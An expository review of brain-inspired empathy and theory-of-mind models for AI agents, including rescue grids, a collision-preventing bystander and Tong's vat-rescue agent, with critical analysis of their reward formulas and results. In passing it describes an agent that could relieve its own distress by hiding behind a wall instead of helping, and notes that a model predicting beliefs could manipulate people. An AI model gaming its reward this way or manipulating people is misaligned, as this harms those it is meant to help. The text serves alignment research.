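Experiments by Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, make the designer's role easier to see. Their agents try to keep their own energy near a healthy level. In the simplest version, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a hungry partner. An agent that could see its partner's energy level but had no stake in it almost never shared. Sharing appeared when the researchers added the partner's need to the agent's own:

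D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner

D measures how far an agent is from its healthy state, and the agent earns reward by reducing it. An agent that had this formula but could not see its partner's energy passed food very often, apparently to be safe. An agent that had the formula and could see its partner's energy learned to pass food when that energy was low. These results support Zhao and colleagues' view that shared distress can motivate help when knowledge alone does not. But Yoshida and Man wrote the concern for others into the formula and chose its weight of 0.5.

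The agent's goal is a harder problem, because A is rewarded for relieving its own distress, which in this grid it can do only by rescuing B. In a richer world, it might instead turn away, leave the room or paint B green. The psychologist Daniel Batson, whose work Zhao and colleagues cite, sets a higher standard for altruism. In a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *empathy altruism and altruistic personality*, he says the ultimate goal of empathic concern is "to remove the empathy-evoking need". Batson tested this in people by giving some of them an easy way to stop watching a stranger suffer. A similar test would suit Zhao's agent. Judging by the reward formula, A would probably learn to walk behind a wall if that ended its distress and the wall was closer than the rescue point.

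Zhao and colleagues defend the model by arguing that human empathy also activates the observer's own emotional circuits, and that dopamine reinforces whatever relieves the shared feeling. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the motive was designed. Evolution shaped human empathy, and people don't usually call a mother's concern for her child external for that reason. A designed motive can still work when no supervisor is watching, which is what matters most for safety. But the comparison with people doesn't solve the problem of the wall, because people also look away from suffering.

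Their behavioural evidence is weaker. They compare their results with a human experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire gave more weight to others' interests. The model shows the same correlation, but unlike the human result, it was built in by design. More activity in the emotion neurons produces a larger empathy reward, and "altruistic preference" is defined as that reward's share of the total.

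### Mirror neurons that nobody built in

Wyrick's (2025) master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, provides a different kind of evidence, from a small conventional network. The network chose moves for Frog in a game where Frog and Toad can each run out of energy, and a stranded player soon holds up the other. Wyrick trained it on game states labelled with roughly the best move, which was sometimes to help Toad.

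In the network that Wyrick examined most closely, four of the 17 neurons in the first layer responded to distress in either player, though nobody had designed them to. But the circuit that relied most heavily on these mirror-like neurons protected Frog, by making it leap past rough ground. One helping circuit relied entirely on neurons that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's, and another combined both kinds. A shared signal for distress therefore doesn't determine whom the agent will protect, which in Zhao and colleagues' grid depends on the reward and the lack of any other escape.

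Mirror responses may also fade with more learning. A comment on the LessWrong post *empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* illustrates this with chocolate. A brain that has learned to expect pleasure from eating chocolate might at first expect it when someone else eats some. When none follows, the brain should gradually learn the difference, and the empathic response should disappear unless something else maintains it. The same could happen to an agent that keeps seeing red on others without being hurt itself.

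Zhao and colleagues avoid this by training the empathy connections first and then adjusting only the connections that choose actions. They also train the empathy connections with only the strengthening half of STDP, so nothing in the model could weaken the link. Wyrick let the whole network keep learning, and the mirror pattern peaked about when the network became competent at the game, then declined as the network improved further.

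## Theory of mind and self-imagination in artificial agents

The agent in the rescue grid responds to another's distress without working out what the other believes or is about to do. Zhao Feifei has also worked on three models based on theory of mind. Zhao Zhuoya led two of them, published in 2022 and 2023, with Zhao Feifei as a co-author. Haibo Tong led the most recent, with Zhao Feifei and Yi Zeng as corresponding authors. In that model, an agent estimates how its actions will affect others before it acts.

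### A bystander that sees collisions coming

In *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* (2022), Zhao Zhuoya, Lu and colleagues put two "pedestrians" and a bystander on a 7×7 grid, each with its own goal. Walls block the agents' view, so two of them can run into each other at a corner. The bystander can stop a pedestrian that is about to collide with someone.

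The researchers gave the agents three styles of behaviour. A reckless agent earns reward only for getting closer to its goal. An experienced agent also loses 5 points for a collision, so it learns to avoid other agents it can see. A cautious agent is trained to keep away from walls as well, since a wall might hide another agent.

Suppose an experienced pedestrian is nearing the end of a wall while another agent approaches from the far side. A bystander can see both. Its perspective-taking module suppresses whatever only the bystander can see, leaving the pedestrian's view, in which the path is clear. Another module compares the pedestrian's recent positions and classifies the pedestrian as experienced. The action module combines this view and classification to predict that the pedestrian will keep walking. The last module checks where that move leads and labels the result safe or unsafe.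 Here it is unsafe, so the bystander stops the pedestrian.

If the bystander had relied on its own view, it would have expected the pedestrian to dodge. False-belief tests check for this ability to recognise that someone else lacks a piece of information. When a cautious pedestrian is at the same corner, the bystander predicts that the pedestrian will move away from the wall, and leaves it alone.

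Each module is modelled on one or more brain areas. All are small two-layer spiking networks except perspective taking, whose connections are fixed. The module that recognises styles has 14 input neurons and 18 output neurons, six for each style, and the group that fires most determines which style is recognised. This module and the one that predicts actions both learn by R-STDP. The action-prediction module receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The "dopamine" in these two modules therefore rewards accuracy, regardless of whether anyone gets hurt.

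After 300 training episodes, Zhao Zhuoya and colleagues ran 100 random layouts for each style of pedestrian. The other pedestrian and the bystander itself were always reckless. They scored every agent by the same formula:

P = max(50 − 3t − 40c − 10h, 0)

Here t is the number of steps the agent took to reach its goal, c is 1 if it collided with another agent, and h is 1 if it helped. A collision wipes out the score of any agent that needs four steps or more.

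When the bystander used theory of mind, reckless and experienced pedestrians ran into trouble less often, while almost nothing changed for cautious pedestrians, who were seldom at risk. The bystander averaged 35.93 points when the pedestrian was reckless, 37.28 when it was experienced and 37.76 when it was cautious. If the 10-point penalty for helping accounts for the whole difference, the bystander helped reckless pedestrians in about 18 more runs out of 100 than cautious ones, and experienced pedestrians in about 5 more.

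Zhao Zhuoya and colleagues are too generous in calling the model rational for helping others while limiting its own losses. The bystander follows a fixed rule and intervenes whenever it predicts an unsafe state. It loses points for helping, but the rule doesn't include this loss, so it would still intervene if it lost 40 points by doing so. It loses fewer points on cautious pedestrians because they need less help.

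The experiment also compares this bystander only with one that never helps, so it can't show how much perspective taking contributes. A simpler bystander that stopped anyone walking near a blind corner might have prevented many of the same collisions, though it would probably have stopped a lot of cautious pedestrians unnecessarily.

The group titled its summary of the work *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022). The empathy is purely cognitive, because the bystander has no stake in the pedestrian's safety and the researchers decided in advance how it should respond to danger.

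### Predicting others from oneself

*A brain-inspired theory of mind spiking neural network improves multi-agent cooperation* (2023), by Zhao Zhuoya, Zhao Feifei and colleagues, moved from rescue to games in which several agents learn at once. This is harder than learning alone because the other agents keep changing, so a move that worked earlier in training may stop working. In most standard methods, each agent chooses its action from what it observes. In the 2023 model, each agent also predicts what the others will do next and can use that prediction to choose its own action.

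Two modules make the predictions. Self-MAToM (short for multi-agent theory of mind) predicts others from the agent's own experience, and Other-MAToM predicts them from observations of their behavior. Suppose you are carrying a sofa downstairs with a stranger. At the first landing, you expect the stranger to turn left because you would. By the fourth, you expect them to turn right because you have watched them do so three times. Predicting from your own experience works immediately but goes wrong with people unlike you, while predicting from observation takes time.

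*Artificial Empathy* (2026) applies to machines the idea of using oneself as a model of others. It traces the idea to Robert Gordon's 1986 proposal that people often explain others' behaviour by putting themselves in the other's place. In this account, known as simulation theory, people apply their own decision-making to someone else's situation and need no separate theory of how minds work. The idea also fits Yi Zeng's view that a machine needs a self before it can understand anyone else, although the "self" that Self-MAToM requires is only a record of what the agent has learned to do.

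The agents earned higher rewards than agents using standard multi-agent methods in both cooperative and competitive tasks. In a follow-up, *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (2023), Zhao Zhuoya, Zhao Feifei and colleagues had each agent represent the whole group, including itself, from a single shared perspective. This let the agents imagine interactions beforehand, and they again cooperated better than agents using the standard methods.

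These results show that a theory-of-mind module can help, but agents can also cooperate without one. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* describes simulated predators that learned to catch prey together through reinforcement learning alone, with no explicit mechanism for modelling other minds. In some tests, they hunted prey controlled by people.

### Predicting is not caring

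The competitive games are the most informative part of the 2023 work on whether theory of mind makes an AI act well. An agent that predicts where you are going can use the same prediction to clear the way for you or to get there first and block you, depending on its reward.

A language model can be much better at one of the two abilities than the other. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports a test with true-or-false questions about characters in short stories. Many of the questions were about nested states of mind, such as what Ann thinks Ben hopes Clara knows. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, performed at about the level of human adults. Some researchers doubt that such scores reveal real theory of mind, because small changes to the prompt can affect them. This doubt matters less for safety, because a system that predicts people's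 beliefs well enough can use the predictions to help or manipulate them, whether or not it has real theory of mind.

The earlier agents probably lacked a motive of their own, rather than the ability to predict. The 2022 bystander's motive came from a fixed rule, and the 2023 agents' motives came from the game. Tong's model is meant to produce the motive and the understanding together.

### Thirty imaginary purposes

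In a Chinese story, a child falls into a large water vat, and the young Sima Guang smashes the vat to let the water out. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turns this story into a grid world. The agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can move, wait or smash, and smashing destroys every vat directly next to the agent. Another agent, which the paper calls a human, may be trapped in one of the vats. The task reward includes nothing about vats or people. Ideally, the agent would free anyone who is trapped, leave other vats intact, and then go to its goal.

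If the agent itself walks into a vat, it is stuck there until the episode ends, which is how it learns the effects of being trapped.

The agent needs some measure of how good or bad a situation is that doesn't depend on its current task. Tong and colleagues adapted one from attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed to stop AI systems from causing needless damage. The program invents 30 reward functions that assign random numbers between 0 and 1 to each combination of situation and action. They stand for 30 purposes that the agent doesn't have but might have had. For each one it learns a value function Q, which estimates how much reward the agent could collect from a given situation:

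Q_i(s, a) ← max[Q_i(s, a), R_i(s, a) + γ · max Q_i(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and s′ is the situation that follows. R_i is the i-th random reward, and the inner maximum picks the best next action a′. The discount γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. A situation that leaves many possibilities open will score well for most purposes, because the agent can go wherever the reward is, while being stuck in a vat will score badly for most of them.

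The term "self-imagination" overstates what the agent does. It updates all 30 value functions from its ordinary experience in the grid and then looks up the results, rather than simulating possible futures before it moves. The update rule never lowers an estimate, because it keeps the larger of the old and new values. This is harmless in a grid where the same action always has the same effect. If outcomes were partly random, the estimates would reflect the best outcome the agent had experienced, as if it happened every time.

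The value functions provide two further rewards. A penalty for side effects compares acting with doing nothing (∅) and counts only the losses:

R_nse(s, a) = average over i of |min(0, Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅))|

Smashing a vat is irreversible, so any imaginary purpose that was best served with the vat intact loses value. The empathy term uses the same functions but applies them to the other agent's situation:

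R_emp(s, a) = average over i of [Q_i(s_other, a) − Q_i(s_other, ∅)]

The notation is a little loose, because a is the helper's action and not the trapped agent's. The intended question is how much better off the agent would be, if it were in the other's place, after the smash than without it. Unlike the penalty, this term counts gains as well as losses. The total reward combines everything:

R_total = (R_env − α · R_nse + β · R_emp) / ((α + β) / 2)

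R_env is the task reward, and α and β set how much the side effects and the other agent matter.

The following numbers are invented, and use three imaginary purposes instead of 30. The agent is standing next to a vat with someone inside.

| Imaginary purpose | Agent's own value: wait → smash | Value in the trapped agent's place: wait → smash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 → 58 | 60 → 66 |
| 2 | 50 → 51 | 70 → 71 |
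| 3 | 70 → 69 | 50 → 61 |

The agent's losses are 2, 0 and 1, so the side-effect penalty is 1. The gains in the trapped agent's place are 6, 1 and 11, so the empathy term is 6. With α and β both set to 10, smashing the vat earns (−0.01 − 10 + 60) / 10, or about 5. If the vat were empty, the empathy term would disappear and smashing would earn about −1. Waiting earns almost zero in either case. The agent should therefore smash the vat only when someone is in it.

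### Six arrangements of vats

Tong and colleagues tested the agent in six layouts and then removed parts of the reward to see what each part contributed. The table gives the percentage of vats left intact and, where someone was trapped, the percentage of people rescued.

| Layout | Task reward alone | Task + penalty | Task + empathy | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the route, nobody trapped | 3.8 intact | 99.5 intact | 0.7 intact | 99.2 intact |
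| Person in a vat on the route | 1.3 intact, 98.7 rescued | 99.7 intact, 0.3 rescued | 0 intact, 100 rescued | 0.2 intact, 99.8 rescued |
| Person in a vat off to the side | 100 intact, 0 rescued | 100 intact, 0 rescued | 0.2 intact, 99.8 rescued | 0.2 intact, 99.8 rescued |
| C-shaped layout, nobody trapped | 49.9 intact | 66.6 intact | 49.7 intact | 66.6 intact |
| C-shaped layout, one person trapped | 50.2 intact, 0.3 rescued | 73.3 intact, 0.2 rescued | 49.8 intact, 99.8 rescued | 50.2 intact, 99.5 rescued |
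| Detour needed to spare an empty vat | 97.3 intact, 3.5 rescued | 100 intact, 0 rescued | 56.1 intact, 100 rescued | 51.9 intact, 99.7 rescued |

With the task reward alone, the program is an ordinary DQN, the standard reinforcement learner from the snow-clearing comparison. It rescued 98.7% of the people whose vat stood on its route, although it received no reward for rescuing them. Walking into a vat would have trapped it, so it smashed the vat to take the shortest path, which freed the person inside. It rescued nobody when the vat stood off its route.

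The best feature of the experiment is that it compares layouts in which helping is convenient with layouts in which it requires a detour. If only the layout with the person on the route had been tested, DQN might have seemed altruistic. The comparison also showed that empathic DQN, which judges another's state with the agent's own policy, did well when the trapped person was close to its shortest path but poorly when it had to go out of its way.

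With the full reward, the agent solves the rescue problem in every layout. When the person is off to the side, rescues rise from zero to 99.8%, and the agent gives up time on its own task to make them. The two extra terms serve different purposes. Without the empathy term, the agent protects vats and leaves people in them, and without the penalty, it smashes nearly every vat on an empty route.

The evidence on avoiding damage is weaker than Tong and colleagues suggest. They report that the agent avoids side effects in all six layouts, but in the C-shaped layout with nobody trapped, the agent still broke a third of the vats. If there were two vats, as the other figures for that layout suggest, the agent spared both only about a third of the time.

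The detour layout raises a similar problem. From one side of the trapped person, the agent would also hit an empty vat, and Tong and colleagues show a path on which it walks around to avoid this. The average results are worse than this example. With the task and empathy rewards, everyone was rescued and 56.1% of the vats survived, which is possible only if there were at least three vats. Breaking only the occupied one would then have left at least two-thirds intact. With the full reward, which adds the penalty, 51.9% survived, so the agent must often have broken a vat unnecessarily, and the penalty did not help.

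Tong and colleagues noticed that the empathy term alone did about as well as the full reward whenever someone was trapped. They suggest that sparing vats may also be in other people's interests. The formula offers a simpler explanation, because it scores the other agent's situation using the same 30 imaginary purposes. Some of these are better served with vats intact, so needless damage also counts as a loss to the other agent.

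The results changed little when the researchers varied α and β between 1 and 20, except that at 1 the penalty was too weak and the agent smashed empty vats to save time. The method also worked when they replaced the network's ordinary units with spiking neurons. They trained this version with a form of backpropagation, the usual method for deep networks, rather than STDP. The method therefore doesn't depend on spikes or brain-like learning rules, and is brain-inspired mainly in its use of the idea of putting oneself in another's place.

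### Whose welfare the agent measures

Tong's agent has a better motive in one respect than the agent with artificial distress, which might have escaped its own discomfort by walking behind a wall. Tong's agent gets no reward for walking away from a trapped person, because the empathy term depends on that person's situation and not on how the agent feels. It can get the reward only by improving that situation, at least as the agent measures it.

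The empathy term never penalises doing nothing, though, because doing nothing is the baseline. An agent that stood by while someone fell into a vat would lose no points. Tong and colleagues didn't test this, since the other agent in their grid never moves.

A larger difficulty is that the agent measures another's welfare by its own possibilities. Tong and colleagues improved on empathic DQN by choosing random purposes, partly to avoid assuming that everyone has the same task, but they still assume that the same situations are good for everyone. If a goldfish lived in the vat, the agent would treat the vat as a place where it had once been stuck, smash it, and count this as a rescue. It would also smash the vat if a person were hiding there from someone dangerous. Having more possibilities is often good for people, but it isn't always what they want.

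The agent can also recognise only harms it has already experienced. It acts at random for the first 500 of its 10,000 training episodes, which gives it many chances to get stuck in a vat. This does no real damage in a simulation, but a household robot couldn't learn about drowning this way. Most of what it would need to know about human suffering has no counterpart in its own experience.

The grid also makes empathy easier because the agent sees all of it, and one layer of its input marks the other agent's exact position. The agent therefore never has to work out which parts of its environment are other agents. Finding agents without such labels and reconstructing how they make decisions are the two problems that *Artificial Empathy* sets out to address.

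Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple and that their mechanism is "not predicated on enabling agents to comprehend human morality". They hoped to use large language models in later work, which might help with the goldfish, since a language model already encodes the fact that fish need water. Zhao Feifei's group does not appear to have published a version of their agent that uses one. The closest work on language models comes from other researchers, who train a model to represent itself and others more similarly, in the hope that it will treat them more alike. *Artificial Empathy* criticises this approach as based mainly on intuition and dependent on correctly finding the model's representations of itself and of others.
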